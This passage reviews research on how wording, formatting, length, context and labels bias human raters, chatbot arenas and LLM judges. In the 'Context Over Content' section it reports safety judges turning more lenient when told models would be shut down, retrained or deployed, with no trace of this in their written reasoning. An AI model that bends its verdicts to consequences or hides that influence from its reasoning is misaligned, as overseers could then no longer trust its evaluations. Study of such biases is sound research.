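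The average scores better show whether checking for errors first could change a ranking. In the first experiment, people who rated only overall quality put Falcon slightly ahead of MPT, another open model, by 3.79 to 3.76. Those who had looked for errors put MPT ahead by 3.77 to 3.66, and they did mark fewer errors of most kinds in MPT's outputs. This swap at the top could easily be chance, since Falcon's lead in the first group was only 0.03 points. In the second experiment, both groups ranked the five models in the same order, apart from a tie.

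If priming is real, a developer who wants overall scores to reflect factual accuracy could use it by asking about errors first. But the scores would also depend on which errors the developer listed, and raters might ignore other qualities that matter to users.

### References and explanations as signs of quality

More recent experiments have tested features that look like evidence. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine search queries, such as how often adults need vaccines. Some participants, chosen at random, saw reference links with the answers, and others did not. The links increased trust, and invalid or made-up links increased it as much as valid ones.

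A good reference adds substance because it lets a reader check a claim, but people here responded to the presence of references and not to their validity. Li and Aral measured trust by averaging agreement with five statements, including that the answer was accurate, complete and trustworthy. People who agreed with one statement usually agreed with the others. Perhaps accurate answers were also complete, or perhaps people based all five ratings on one general impression. Either way, the average can't show how much the references changed judgments of accuracy alone.

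Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, describe the same tendency among researchers who specialise in communication technology. Three members of the team evaluated answers from four chatbots without knowing which chatbot had written each one. They took length, density and large numbers of references as signs of quality, even when the references were irrelevant or did not exist. Google's Gemini answered one question about bus passengers' rights in 1,551 words and Mistral's LeChat answered it in 386, but the longer answer did not contain better information.

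The team used a different evaluation form in each of three rounds. In the first, evaluators scored separate criteria from 1 to 5. Some judged correctness by depth, and their comments sometimes contradicted their scores. The second form hid the names of the criteria and showed only the questions, but evaluators still confused the criteria. The third round replaced the scales with a yes-or-no checklist of errors and used prompts with false premises. One prompt was about changes in a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly answered that the charter did not exist but then listed changes anyway, and none of the evaluators reported the problem.

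The study had three evaluators, all from the research team, so its observations are detailed but can't establish how common the problem is. The questions changed along with the forms, so we also can't tell whether the checklist worked better than the scales. The study does show that experience and a direct request to look for errors aren't always enough.

Explanations can also make wrong answers more believable. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), adding an explanation made people rely more on a model's answer and rate it more highly, whether the answer was right or wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured the problem directly, asking people whether answers were correct and calculating

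false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct

People judged more answers correct when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. False trust was lowest among people who saw arguments both for and against the answer. Giving raters reasons to doubt an answer may therefore help more than asking a narrower question, although it also changes the information they receive. Other researchers give raters more context about who is asking and why.

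### Length under broad and narrow questions

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals a narrow question about substance: "Is the LLM's response correct?" Each participant judged 15 GPT-5 responses to problems from a critical thinking test. In seven of the responses, the researchers had changed the final conclusion to a wrong one but left the reasoning intact, so a careful reader could have noticed the mismatch.

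People caught an estimated 25% of the errors in short responses (confidence interval 13% to 42%), 54% in medium ones (36% to 71%) and 31% in long ones (17% to 49%). Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium length may help people think critically. But the intervals overlap, and the researchers sorted the responses by length afterwards, which left only two or three wrong responses in each group. One unusually easy problem could have produced the higher rate for medium responses. There is stronger evidence that people accepted a large share of the wrong conclusions overall, even when asked directly about correctness.

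*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) links length with both overall ratings and narrower judgments in a much larger dataset. It analysed PRISM, a public collection in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 chatbot responses in late 2023. The researchers, who also analysed people's favourite pictures in the AI art test, compared up to four responses to each prompt and adjusted for which model had written them.

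A response one standard deviation longer than competing responses scored 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. More lists and headings added 1.9 points. When participants rated their chosen response on specific qualities after the conversation, they tended to see longer responses as more "factual and informative", and responses with more lists and headings as more helpful.

The question was too broad to establish that length influenced a narrow judgment, although this result looks like it did. A longer response may deserve a higher score for being informative even if its facts are no more accurate. People also rated the response after choosing it, when they may have wanted to justify their choice. Chen and colleagues had no independent record of which responses were correct.

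People also differed in how much they rewarded length. Those who had asked for shorter responses in earlier conversations rewarded it less in later ratings. The importance people said they placed on qualities such as factuality did not predict how much they rewarded length.

### How arenas adjust their rankings

Public arenas mostly keep their broad question and try to remove the influence of packaging afterwards, by regression. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, give the details of style control, the adjustment that LMSYS introduced in 2024:

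P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ × style difference)

As before, β is a model's strength. The new coefficient γ measures how strongly a style difference is associated with winning. The full version has separate coefficients for length and for the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. Because the same models are compared many times with different answers, the regression can estimate whether a model wins more often when its answer is longer or has more bold text. The adjusted ranking uses only the β values.

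Li and colleagues divide the length difference by the combined length of both answers. Lengths of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) give 20/1020, or about 0.02, while 20 and 40 tokens give 20/60, or about 0.33. This reflects how 20 extra tokens are barely noticeable in a long answer but double a short one. Length had by far the largest coefficient. After the adjustment, small models such as GPT-4o-mini fell and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Arena later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone (LMArena, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*).

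In the French arena Compar:IA, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning. A model that always used that much more bold text than its opponents would lose about 30 leaderboard points once the operators adjusted for it.

Compar:IA now adjusts for length and formatting by default. Zilinskas and colleagues recorded how some models' positions on the live leaderboard changed on 27 July 2026, when it ranked 112 models.

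| Model | Rank without adjustment | Rank with adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |

The adjustment puts a strong model first, but that is not enough to show that it works, because it also leaves Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite well above the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. The result also depends on which features the operators count as style. In the researchers' analysis of an earlier set of votes, adjusting for formatting alone raised GPT-5.3 by 18 places, while adjusting for length, vocabulary and sentence structure as well raised it by 43. Their comparison with independent capability tests found no improvement from the adjustment, but it did not include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, so it cannot show whether those models' large moves were right.

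The data-labelling company Scale AI runs a similar arena inside its own chat application. In its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. Adjusting for formatting alone raised OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth, because Scale AI received many of o3's answers as plain text.

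### When formatting helps the reader

The main objection to these adjustments is that presentation can be part of what makes an answer good. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies on learning, with 12,201 participants, which found that headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people remember and apply material. Someone who votes for a well-organised explanation may therefore be reporting a real benefit. The studies did not ask people to choose between chatbot answers, but they are evidence that some formatting is useful.

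In the French votes, people also seemed to reward formatting where it was useful. Code blocks, which set computer code apart from ordinary text, were associated with 13% higher odds of winning on coding requests but 6% lower odds on writing tasks. These figures are exploratory because the researchers sorted the requests with an untested set of keywords. Still, a fixed preference for code blocks would not produce opposite results.

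Length raises the same difficulty. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning problem, where writing out the steps can make an answer both longer and more likely to be correct. If people prefer the longer answer because it is correct, the regression will still attribute some of that preference to length, and the adjustment will remove some of the credit the model should get for being correct.

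In Scale AI's data, people tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, even after the company adjusted for length and formatting. Waiting time should have no value to readers, but they may take the delay as a sign of careful thinking, as Scale AI suggests. Alternatively, slower models may write better answers in ways that the equation doesn't measure. An apparent preference for bold text could also reflect unmeasured differences in quality.

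How much voters have seen of a model may matter too. In the French arena, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning after a single exchange, but only 7% higher odds after several. Voters may rely less on visual cues once they have seen how a model handles follow-up questions. But voters choose whether to continue, so those who had longer conversations may have had different requests or read more carefully.

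Li and colleagues planned randomised trials of length and formatting, and in September 2026 Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for one. Showing people the same content with and without formatting would test whether formatting changes votes, but not whether those votes were mistaken, because the formatted version might be easier to use. Saphra and colleagues recommend measuring what people can do with a text, as translation researchers have done by giving readers comprehension questions. If readers voted for the formatted version but understood it no better than the unformatted one, the case for adjusting the ranking would be much stronger.

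## Experiments that tell raters the setting of an answer

Whether a long explanation or a list of steps is useful depends on who asked and why, which raters usually don't know. For example, a rater might compare two answers to "Is coffee good for you?", one praising coffee's antioxidants and the other warning about blood pressure. The first would suit most people but could mislead someone with hypertension. A rater who knows nothing about the person asking has to imagine someone or choose on other grounds, such as layout.

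Information about the setting can therefore help raters judge substance. In the weighting model, rewording a question changes the weights on substance and packaging. Telling raters that the user has hypertension can instead change how much the answers differ in substance, because one answer now serves the user worse, and a change in the preferred answer for that reason is not bias.

### Adding context to incomplete queries

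*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) reports the most thorough test with human raters. It studies underspecified queries, which leave out information that affects what a good answer would be. GPT-4o classed 76% of 3,580 queries from five language-model test sets as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as incomplete (a query could be in several classes). The 76% somewhat overstates the problem, because a rater can still recognise a bad answer to some open-ended queries, such as "How do antibiotics work?"

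The researchers represented the missing context as follow-up questions with answers. For someone who wants a five-day itinerary in Switzerland, one question was about the budget, with "economy", "mid-range" and "luxury" as possible answers. Language models generated the questions and filtered them down to those that three models all rated important, about nine per query. GPT-4o then picked one consistent set of answers, so the users were invented. People who checked a sample considered about 76% of the questions important, so raters also received some context that hardly mattered.

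Malaviya and colleagues compared three conditions:

- No context: the models answered the bare query, and raters saw only the query and the answers.
- Context for raters: the models still answered the bare query, but raters also saw the context.
- Context for both: the models wrote their answers for the stated context, and raters saw it too.

Crowd workers were randomly assigned to conditions. In each condition, three workers judged each of 100 queries for each of three model pairs, giving 2,700 ratings in total. Five automated judges per model pair did the same for all 1,881 queries that seemed to need context.

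### When the ranking flipped

The table shows how often each model's answer won a majority of the votes when GPT-4o was compared with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both models date from 2024 and newer ones have replaced them, so the results are useful only for showing how context affected the votes.

| Condition | People: GPT-4o | People: Gemini | People: tie | Judges: GPT-4o | Judges: Gemini | Judges: tie |
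|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 40.2% | 48.8% | 11.0% | 39.1% | 53.0% | 7.9% |
| Context for raters | 40.9% | 50.5% | 8.6% | 53.7% | 46.0% | 0.3% |
| Context for both | 52.8% | 33.0% | 14.3% | 68.1% | 31.8% | 0.2% |

People preferred Gemini to GPT-4o both without context and when only they had it. They preferred GPT-4o only when the models had the context too, which meant that people were reading different answers. This change in people's preference suggests that GPT-4o made better use of the context, but it does not show that context changes how people judge a given answer. In the two other pairs, people's favourite model also stayed the same when only raters had context.

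Context may still have affected people's judgments. The percentages imply that between 82 and 93 queries in each condition had a clear majority. Gemini's lead went from 8.5 points to 9.7 when raters got the context, but that change has a margin of error of about 28 points. Even the reversal in the last row, a swing of 28 points, is only just outside the margin of error.

The automated judges covered many more queries, and their preference did flip when only they had the context. The swing was too large to be chance, but the judges' instructions had also changed. Judges without context were asked which response was better, while judges with context were told to check whether each response incorporated each follow-up answer and choose the one that incorporated more. Counting follow-up answers this way will seldom produce a tie, which would explain why ties almost disappeared. The new instructions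 may therefore have contributed as much to the flip as the context did.

Human raters also agreed slightly more when context was provided. The published figures imply that, across the three pairs of models, all three raters gave the same verdict on about 26% of examples without context, 31% when only the raters had context and 36% when the models had it too. Guessing would produce between 11% and 25%, depending on how often raters chose a tie, so agreement without context was low. But only one of the six increases that Malaviya and colleagues tested was statistically significant.

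### Fewer justifications based on surface features

Raters and automated judges also explained their choices. GPT-4o sorted the explanations into those about surface features, such as clarity, style, tone and length, and those about content, such as relevance, correctness, completeness and fit with the context. Explanations about surface features were 5 to 7 percentage points less common when raters had context. Malaviya and colleagues conclude that context can help evaluators avoid relying on surface features.

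Besides reading the context, people in the context conditions had to say whether each answer satisfied each constraint before giving an overall preference. With about nine constraints and two answers, that meant some 18 small judgments about what the answers said. People without context gave their overall preference without this step. Raters who have just worked through a checklist will probably mention it when they explain their preference, much as marking errors first may have influenced the overall scores in Hosking and colleagues' experiment. The drop could therefore come from the context, the checklist or both.

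The result was almost guaranteed for the automated judges because their prompt told them to mention in the justification which aspects of the context the chosen response had incorporated better.

The two categories could also exaggerate how far context shifts raters' attention from formatting to content. Fit with the context counts as content, and only raters who saw the context could give that reason. Yet some of the follow-up questions were about length or format, such as how long the answer should be or whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions. Suppose a rater likes an answer because it has numbered steps. Without context, the rater might write "it's well laid out", which is a surface-level reason. With context, the same rater might write "it gives the steps the user asked for", which GPT-4o could count as content. The second reason is better, since the user did ask for steps,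 but the rater has not paid any less attention to formatting.

A more direct test would use the votes to estimate how much extra length or bold type raised an answer's chances of being chosen, with and without context. Malaviya and colleagues published their data, so this is possible, but 900 human votes per condition would give only a rough estimate. Separating the effect of the context from that of the checklist would require a new experiment in which some raters read the context and then vote straight away.

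### Safety ratings for a particular user

Context matters most when the same advice is fine for one person and harmful to another. Fasting for a day is a minor inconvenience for most people but can be dangerous for someone who takes insulin. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3 rate the safety of health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judge rated each answer once for a generic user and again for a user with a detailed profile. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote the profiles, which covered 14 facts such as income, debt and health.

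Answers that scored about 5 out of 7 for a generic user scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable users and 5 to 6 for users with low vulnerability. This comparison is better controlled than the one with automated judges in *Contextualized Evaluations*, because both prompts used the same scoring method. In both, the judge estimated how likely and how severe any harm would be, considered the answer's safeguards, and combined these into a score.

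But a judge might mark down any answer once it reads that the user is poor or ill, even an answer that is safe for that person. Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's ratings against those of human experts, so the size of the drop is uncertain. In a follow-up, the users' questions included up to five facts about themselves so that the models could adapt their advice, and the scores for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4. The judge's scores therefore apparently depended on the advice as well as the profile.

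Raters who know nothing about the user may also fail to notice which users an answer serves poorly. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how relevant GPT-4o's answers to queries without context were for different kinds of people. The answers seemed to suit Western, better-off and younger or middle-aged users best. Human ratings of a small sample correlated moderately with Gemini's for age (0.65) and culture (0.53), but only weakly for economic situation (0.28), so the finding about better-off users is the least certain.

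### Answering for oneself or for someone else

Researchers also have to decide whose preferences a rater should report. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset from 3,603 people in five countries, who were told to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences". Other projects ask raters to judge on someone else's behalf. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators read a description of a user and chose which of two answers to a coding request served that user better. They were told explicitly that correctness was not the criterion.

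*Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) asked annotators which answer a particular famous person would prefer. Under the guidelines, a preference need not be factual, so an annotator could follow them perfectly and still choose the less accurate answer. In one example, "Donald" might prefer an answer about alternative COVID treatments because he had mentioned several at a White House briefing.

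All three projects tell raters whose preference to judge by, which is better than leaving them to guess. But none of them had one group rate answers for themselves and another group rate the same answers on somebody else's behalf, so their results can't show how much the instruction changes the ratings.

### Choices that will train an AI

The setting also includes what happens to a rating afterwards. Many annotators know that their ratings will train a model, and this might change what they choose. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) tested this idea in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything.

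In the first experiment, 217 people responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session. This group rejected unfair offers ($1 to $3) more often than the control group, by about 0.36 standard deviations according to the published statistics. However, rejecting a $3 offer cost at most 15 cents, because only one round counted towards the bonus, at 5% of its value.

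Another experiment, with 339 people, tested whether participants changed their responses to get better offers from the AI later. It included a group whose responses would train an AI that only other people would meet. These participants rejected unfair offers about as often as those training an AI for themselves, and both groups differed from the control group by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. Direct personal gain is therefore unlikely to explain the change, though Treiman and colleagues note that people may have hoped others would return the favour.

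Only the participants training the AI saw a picture of a webcam, shown in every round with a reminder that the offer would be used for training. A webcam suggests that somebody is watching, which might itself make people insist on fairness. A control group that saw the webcam without any mention of training would have tested this.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), a later paper by the same team, reports the effect again across five experiments. People who had trained an AI also kept up the new behaviour in a later session, after learning that their responses would no longer be used. A rater who has already worked on training data may therefore not be a suitable control when comparing the two settings.

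Why people do this is less clear. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), some participants trained an AI that would later respond to their own proposals. Accepting low offers would have earned them money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them. They rejected unfair offers anyway, which the researchers interpret as intuition rather than calculation. But someone who had thought carefully and wanted a fair AI would also have rejected them. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2024), Kool said that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences at all.

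These experiments are about dividing money, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about ratings of chatbot answers. If something similar happens there, raters may favor what they think an AI ought to say over what they would like to read. That could help developers decide how a model should behave, but make it harder for them to predict which answers customers will enjoy. Researchers could easily test this by giving all raters the same answers and the same question, and telling a random half that their ratings will train a model.

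### Telling an automated judge what is at stake

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) ran a test of this kind, but with automated judges. Three open models judged whether 1,520 fixed answers were safe or unsafe. The answers included clearly safe responses, refusals, and subtly or openly harmful responses. Some prompts added that low-scoring models would be retrained or permanently shut down, while another said that high-scoring models would be deployed to millions of people. Unlike a user's illness, what happens to a model afterwards doesn't affect whether its answer is safe, so a consistent shift in the judgments would be bias.

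The judges became slightly more lenient. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points towards "safe" on two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, but their detailed results don't support averages that large. Averaging those results over both benchmarks gives shifts of 0.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the judge and the stated consequence. The shift averaged 2.7 points on HarmBench and 0.5 on WildGuard.

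The largest shift on these benchmarks was 9.8 points. A version of DeepSeek-R1 labeled 33.1% of the subtly harmful HarmBench answers unsafe under the plain prompt, and 23.3% under a prompt stating that high scores would lead to deployment. On WildGuard, the deployment prompt instead raised the share of subtly harmful answers that the same judge labeled unsafe by 2.4 points, so the 9.8-point shift is probably partly due to chance.

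Gupta and colleagues also searched this judge's written reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences, and found none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning won't reveal the bias. But the search terms included "consequence" and "production", which a model could easily use when discussing harmful advice, so a count of zero is surprising. I would want to rule out a fault in the search before relying on this result.

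The researchers expected the promise of deployment to make judges stricter, but it made them more lenient on average, as the threats did. They suggest that any high stakes make a judge avoid conflict. The leniency may have a simpler cause, because the prompts differed in more than the stakes. The plain prompt was only "You are a helpful AI assistant", while the others added a heading in capitals, a statement that this was an evaluation, and the consequence. A prompt with all of these except the consequence would show whether the stakes mattered.

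## Controlled tests on language models used as judges

Researchers can give a language model judge the same item under every wording and see exactly which verdicts change, because the model normally keeps no memory between requests. They can usually give each human rater only one wording, because someone who has just called a comment toxic will remember that when asked whether it is non-toxic, and will probably try to be consistent.

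Researchers can also easily send an automated judge the same request several times to see how often its verdicts change when the wording stays the same. If a judge changes 1% of its verdicts on an exact repeat and 10% after a rewording, most of the changes after the rewording come from the wording. Dsouza and Kovatchev could not say how much of the mismatch between people's ratings and choices came from the response format, because none of their annotators used the same format twice.

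A hundred thousand verdicts from one model still come from a single rater, so they show very precisely how that model judges those items but provide little evidence of how other models would judge them.

### Toxic or non-toxic

In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 language models to judge whether answers to factual questions were truthful, whether responses to harmful requests gave concrete guidance, whether comments were toxic and whether sentences were grammatical. For each item, they asked the models whether the property held and, in a separate request, whether it did not. They used 300 responses to harmful requests and 1,000 items for each of the other three tasks.

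Take a single online comment. A judge that answers yes to "is the following TEXT toxic?" should answer no when the question says "non-toxic" instead. If it answers yes to both or no to both, the item counts as inconsistent, and a judge's inconsistency is the percentage of such items. The researchers also measured each judge's tendency to agree:

tendency to agree = (share of items with two yeses − share with two noes) / 2

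The table shows six of the judges. Inconsistency is the average over the four tasks, and the tendency to agree is in percentage points.

| Judge | Inconsistency | Tendency to agree |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 66.3% | +0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.5% | −18.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 26.4% | −3.5 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 7.9% | +2.4 |
| GPT-5 | 5.8% | −1.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.7% | −0.8 |

Random guessing would produce an inconsistency of 50%. A judge can exceed that only by often giving the same answer to both questions, as LLaMA 3.2 1B did for 92% of the sentences in the grammar task. Both judges above 50% on that task are very small models that few developers would trust with an evaluation. The larger ones mostly stayed below 10%, but larger models were not always more consistent. Qwen 2.5 14B gave inconsistent answers on 71% of the toxicity items, compared with 6% for the 7B version, although the 14B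 model was among the most consistent judges on grammar.

All four of Meta's LLaMA models leaned towards agreeing and all four OpenAI models towards rejecting, which Hwang and colleagues interpret as a property of each model family. The leanings were small, at most 2.4 points in either family, and models from one company are too similar to count as independent evidence. But the leanings do affect which kind of contradiction occurs. The published figures imply that LLaMA 3.3 70B answered yes to both framings in roughly four in five of its contradictions, while GPT-5-mini answered no to both in about two thirds of its contradictions.

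Some contradictions would occur even if the wording stayed the same. To measure this, the researchers ran GPT-5-mini three times on identical prompts, and its verdicts disagreed on 0.8% of items, far below 5.7%. They did not test the other 13 judges this way, so the share of those judges' contradictions due to noise is unknown.

If the two questions are exact opposites, one answer in every contradictory pair must be wrong. An inconsistency of 5.7% then means that at least 2.8% of all verdicts are wrong, not counting items where the judge was consistently mistaken. But the questions may not be exact opposites, since someone could reasonably think a mildly rude comment is neither toxic nor quite "non-toxic" and answer no to both.

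Borderline items probably account for some of the other contradictions too. In one example, GPT-5 judged a response that outlined a video game glorifying violence against civilians. It answered yes when asked whether the response gave concrete guidance, citing the specific design elements. It also answered yes when asked whether the response avoided concrete guidance, because the description was generic. Either reading is defensible, and GPT-5's choice between them seems to have depended on how the question was worded.

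The experiment covers only negation in English. Two other tests used rewordings meant to preserve meaning. *JudgeSense* (2026) used 880 items to compare 25 judges' agreement across wordings with their agreement on exact repeats. Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks. Agreement fell by 0.181 on the task with an ordered rating scale and by at most 0.057 on the others, perhaps because a scale gives a judge more neighbouring answers to switch between. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran two judges 20 times on each of ten questions with two prompts, and the majority verdict changed between prompts for several questions. One prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so the prompts differed in more than phrasing.

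### The same text as more and less helpful

The broadest of these experiments is in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (Agrawal and Mamidi, 2026), which tested the decision models Jev from TypeSafe, Clef Flash from Cloudflare and Perplexity Decider. Decision models return a choice or a score with probabilities and write no explanation. Developers use them because they are much cheaper and faster than asking a chatbot to write out a judgment.

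The judges assessed how funny short texts were, how helpful responses were and how good summaries were. Each task had one dataset of pairs to choose between and one of single texts to score, making six datasets of 1,500 items each. People had already judged every item, and the researchers took half the items from those on which people mostly agreed and half from those on which they disagreed. Each model judged every pair in 28 versions and every single text in 24, including exact repeats, for a total of 702,000 judgments across the three models.

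Most of the added information had a matched control. To test a claim about authorship, for example, the researchers labeled one text as human-written and the other as AI-written, then swapped the labels. They also ran a version in which both sources read "Not provided". Adding the "Not provided" lines alone lowered Jev's probability of choosing the summary originally listed first by 4.7 points, so the control was necessary. Comparing the two swapped versions avoids this effect because both have the same layout.

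Agrawal and Mamidi tested question framing by asking judges which text was worse instead of which was better. A consistent judge should pick the text it did not choose as better. The table shows how often each judge picked the same text for both questions, and how often its choice changed when the same question was repeated exactly. The last column covers endorsements, discussed below.

| Task and judge | Same text picked as better and worse | Choice changed on an exact repeat | Choice changed when endorsements were swapped |
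|---|---|---|---|
| Humour, Jev | 12.7% | 3.2% | 22.0% |
| Humour, Clef | 28.5% | 3.0% | 10.1% |
| Humour, Perplexity | 9.2% | 0.1% | 40.4% |
| Helpfulness, Jev | 13.5% | 2.6% | 18.3% |
| Helpfulness, Clef | 67.7% | 3.2% | 9.7% |
| Helpfulness, Perplexity | 9.2% | 0.0% | 27.1% |
| Summaries, Jev | 17.9% | 1.7% | 16.2% |
| Summaries, Clef | 45.6% | 2.7% | 12.5% |
| Summaries, Perplexity | 11.4% | 0.0% | 34.2% |

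When asked which of two responses was more helpful and, separately, which was less helpful, Clef picked the same response in 67.7% of pairs. It apparently often answered the "less helpful" question as though it still asked for the more helpful response. Had it ignored the word "less" completely, the figure would have been close to 97%, since it changed about 3% of its choices when the same question was repeated. The preferences inferred from its "less helpful" answers matched people's only 46% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

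Clef was also the weakest judge of helpfulness under the ordinary question, matching people's preferences 62% of the time. On summaries it matched them 74% of the time, about as well as the other models, yet the reversed question still lowered that by 23 points, a problem that an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed.

Perplexity had the opposite pattern. Its preferred text changed in 9% to 11% of pairs, but its average agreement with people stayed almost the same because about as many changes moved toward people's choices as away from them. A developer who checked only the average would conclude that the wording made no difference.

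Developers seldom ask a judge the reversed question, which answer is worse, but best-worst scaling, one of the formats Popp and colleagues tried with people, includes it. A safety team looking for the most harmful of several responses would ask something similar.

The order and labels of the options also affected the judgments. Jev favoured the summary shown second by 6.1 points. Order had almost no effect on Clef, but it favoured the summary labelled B by 8.2 points and, on humour, the text labelled A by 8.6. Warning a model may not help, because *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* (Brucks and Toubia, 2025) found that both biases persisted when older models were told that the order and labels of the items were random.

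Adding a "no preference" option had little effect on judgments of helpfulness and summaries because the judges almost never chose it. They didn't choose it for any of the 53 pairs of responses that people had rated about equally helpful. They chose it more often for humour. When most people had found neither text funnier, Perplexity chose it 47% of the time and Clef 10%. So a low rate of ties from an automated judge is poor evidence that one answer is usually better.

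### Endorsements, author labels and the form of the answer

In the endorsement test, the words "80% of previous readers preferred this option" appeared above one text and "20%" above the other. Although the prompt included an instruction to assess only the text and described the reader feedback as separate, all three judges leaned towards the endorsed text in every task. Perplexity almost never changed its choice when given exactly the same prompt again, but swapping the percentages changed its choice in 40% of the humour pairs.

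Following the feedback was an error, because the judges had been told to set it aside and the researchers had invented it. Without that instruction, using the percentages would have been sensible, since most readers' real preference is good evidence of which joke is funnier. Accuracy fell less than you would expect from the number of changed choices. Compared with unspecified feedback, the invented endorsements lowered Perplexity's agreement with people on humour by only 5 or 6 points, perhaps because they mostly changed choices between pairs that were already close.

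Author labels had a much larger effect on choices than on scores. When Clef chose between two summaries, swapping the human and AI labels shifted the probability of choosing a given summary by 32 percentage points and changed 40% of its choices. When it scored single summaries for relevance, the human label raised the score by 0.1% of the scale's range. Across all the judges and tasks, labels raised or lowered scores by at most 1.6%.

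The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that scores are 20 times more resistant to labels. A tiny shift in scores can reverse a choice. If a judge would score two summaries at 70 and 69 out of 100, a bonus of 1.5 points for the second puts it ahead. The choice test also swapped two labels at once, while the scoring test changed one. And the judges chose the "better" summary from one dataset but scored "relevance" in another, which is a narrower question.

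Outside information can also shift scores. Telling Perplexity that previous readers had rated a text highly, rather than poorly, raised its humour scores by 21% of the scale. The same claim raised Jev's helpfulness scores by 16%.

*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) compares the formats more fairly because its judges both voted for the best post and rated posts' qualities, using the same 30 blog posts. Labels naming ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, sometimes falsely, shifted the votes by up to 50 points but the ratings by no more than 12. Judges favoured posts labelled "Claude" and marked down posts labelled "Gemini", whoever had written them. With only ten topics, chance probably inflated the 50-point maximum, but the difference between the formats is in the same direction. In studies of people, too,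 crowd workers who chose between two labelled texts reacted more strongly than readers who rated one.

Changing the rating scale can also move scores while barely changing the ranking. When Agrawal and Mamidi replaced Jev's four humour levels with seven, its scores fell by 7.6% of the scale, but the texts stayed in nearly the same order. The top level had changed from "Funny" to "Extremely funny", which may explain much of the fall. The fall matters to someone who publishes every text above a fixed score, but not to someone who only wants to know which text is funnier.

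### Nationality, self-labels and filenames

A label can also lead a judge to answer a different question from the one intended. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 political and health topics. The same four models then rated how far they agreed with each statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition named no source. The others attributed the statement to "a person", a person from China, France or the United States, an unnamed language model, or one of the four models by name.

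When no author was named, average agreement was nearly always above 90%. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered agreement for every model. The drop was largest for the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, at 6.2 points overall and 24.4 points on international politics. On that topic, agreement fell by 14.2 points for Grok 2 and by less than 5 points for the other two models.

The models' written explanations suggest that the scores shifted because the models sometimes judged whether a statement suited its author instead of whether they agreed with it. DeepSeek scored a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China", explaining that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok lowered its score for a statement in favour of universal public healthcare from 95% to 0% when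 the author was American, explaining that the statement didn't match the American system. Germani and Spitale therefore doubt that the pattern reflects hostility towards Chinese people, but it would still distort the judgments of a content-moderation system that was told where its users came from.

These were ratings of agreement with opinions, so they may not predict how a model would grade the quality of an answer. Simply naming a human or an AI as the author moved no model's average by more than 0.9 points from the condition without an author, and OpenAI's o3-mini agreed slightly more under either label. With so many ratings, even differences this small are statistically significant.

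Another label identifies the work as the judge's own. Models often rate their own writing highly, but that could be because the writing is good or because its style is familiar. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided the problem of style by having ten models choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences, so the selections contained none of the models' own wording. The same models then rated 300 such selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities.

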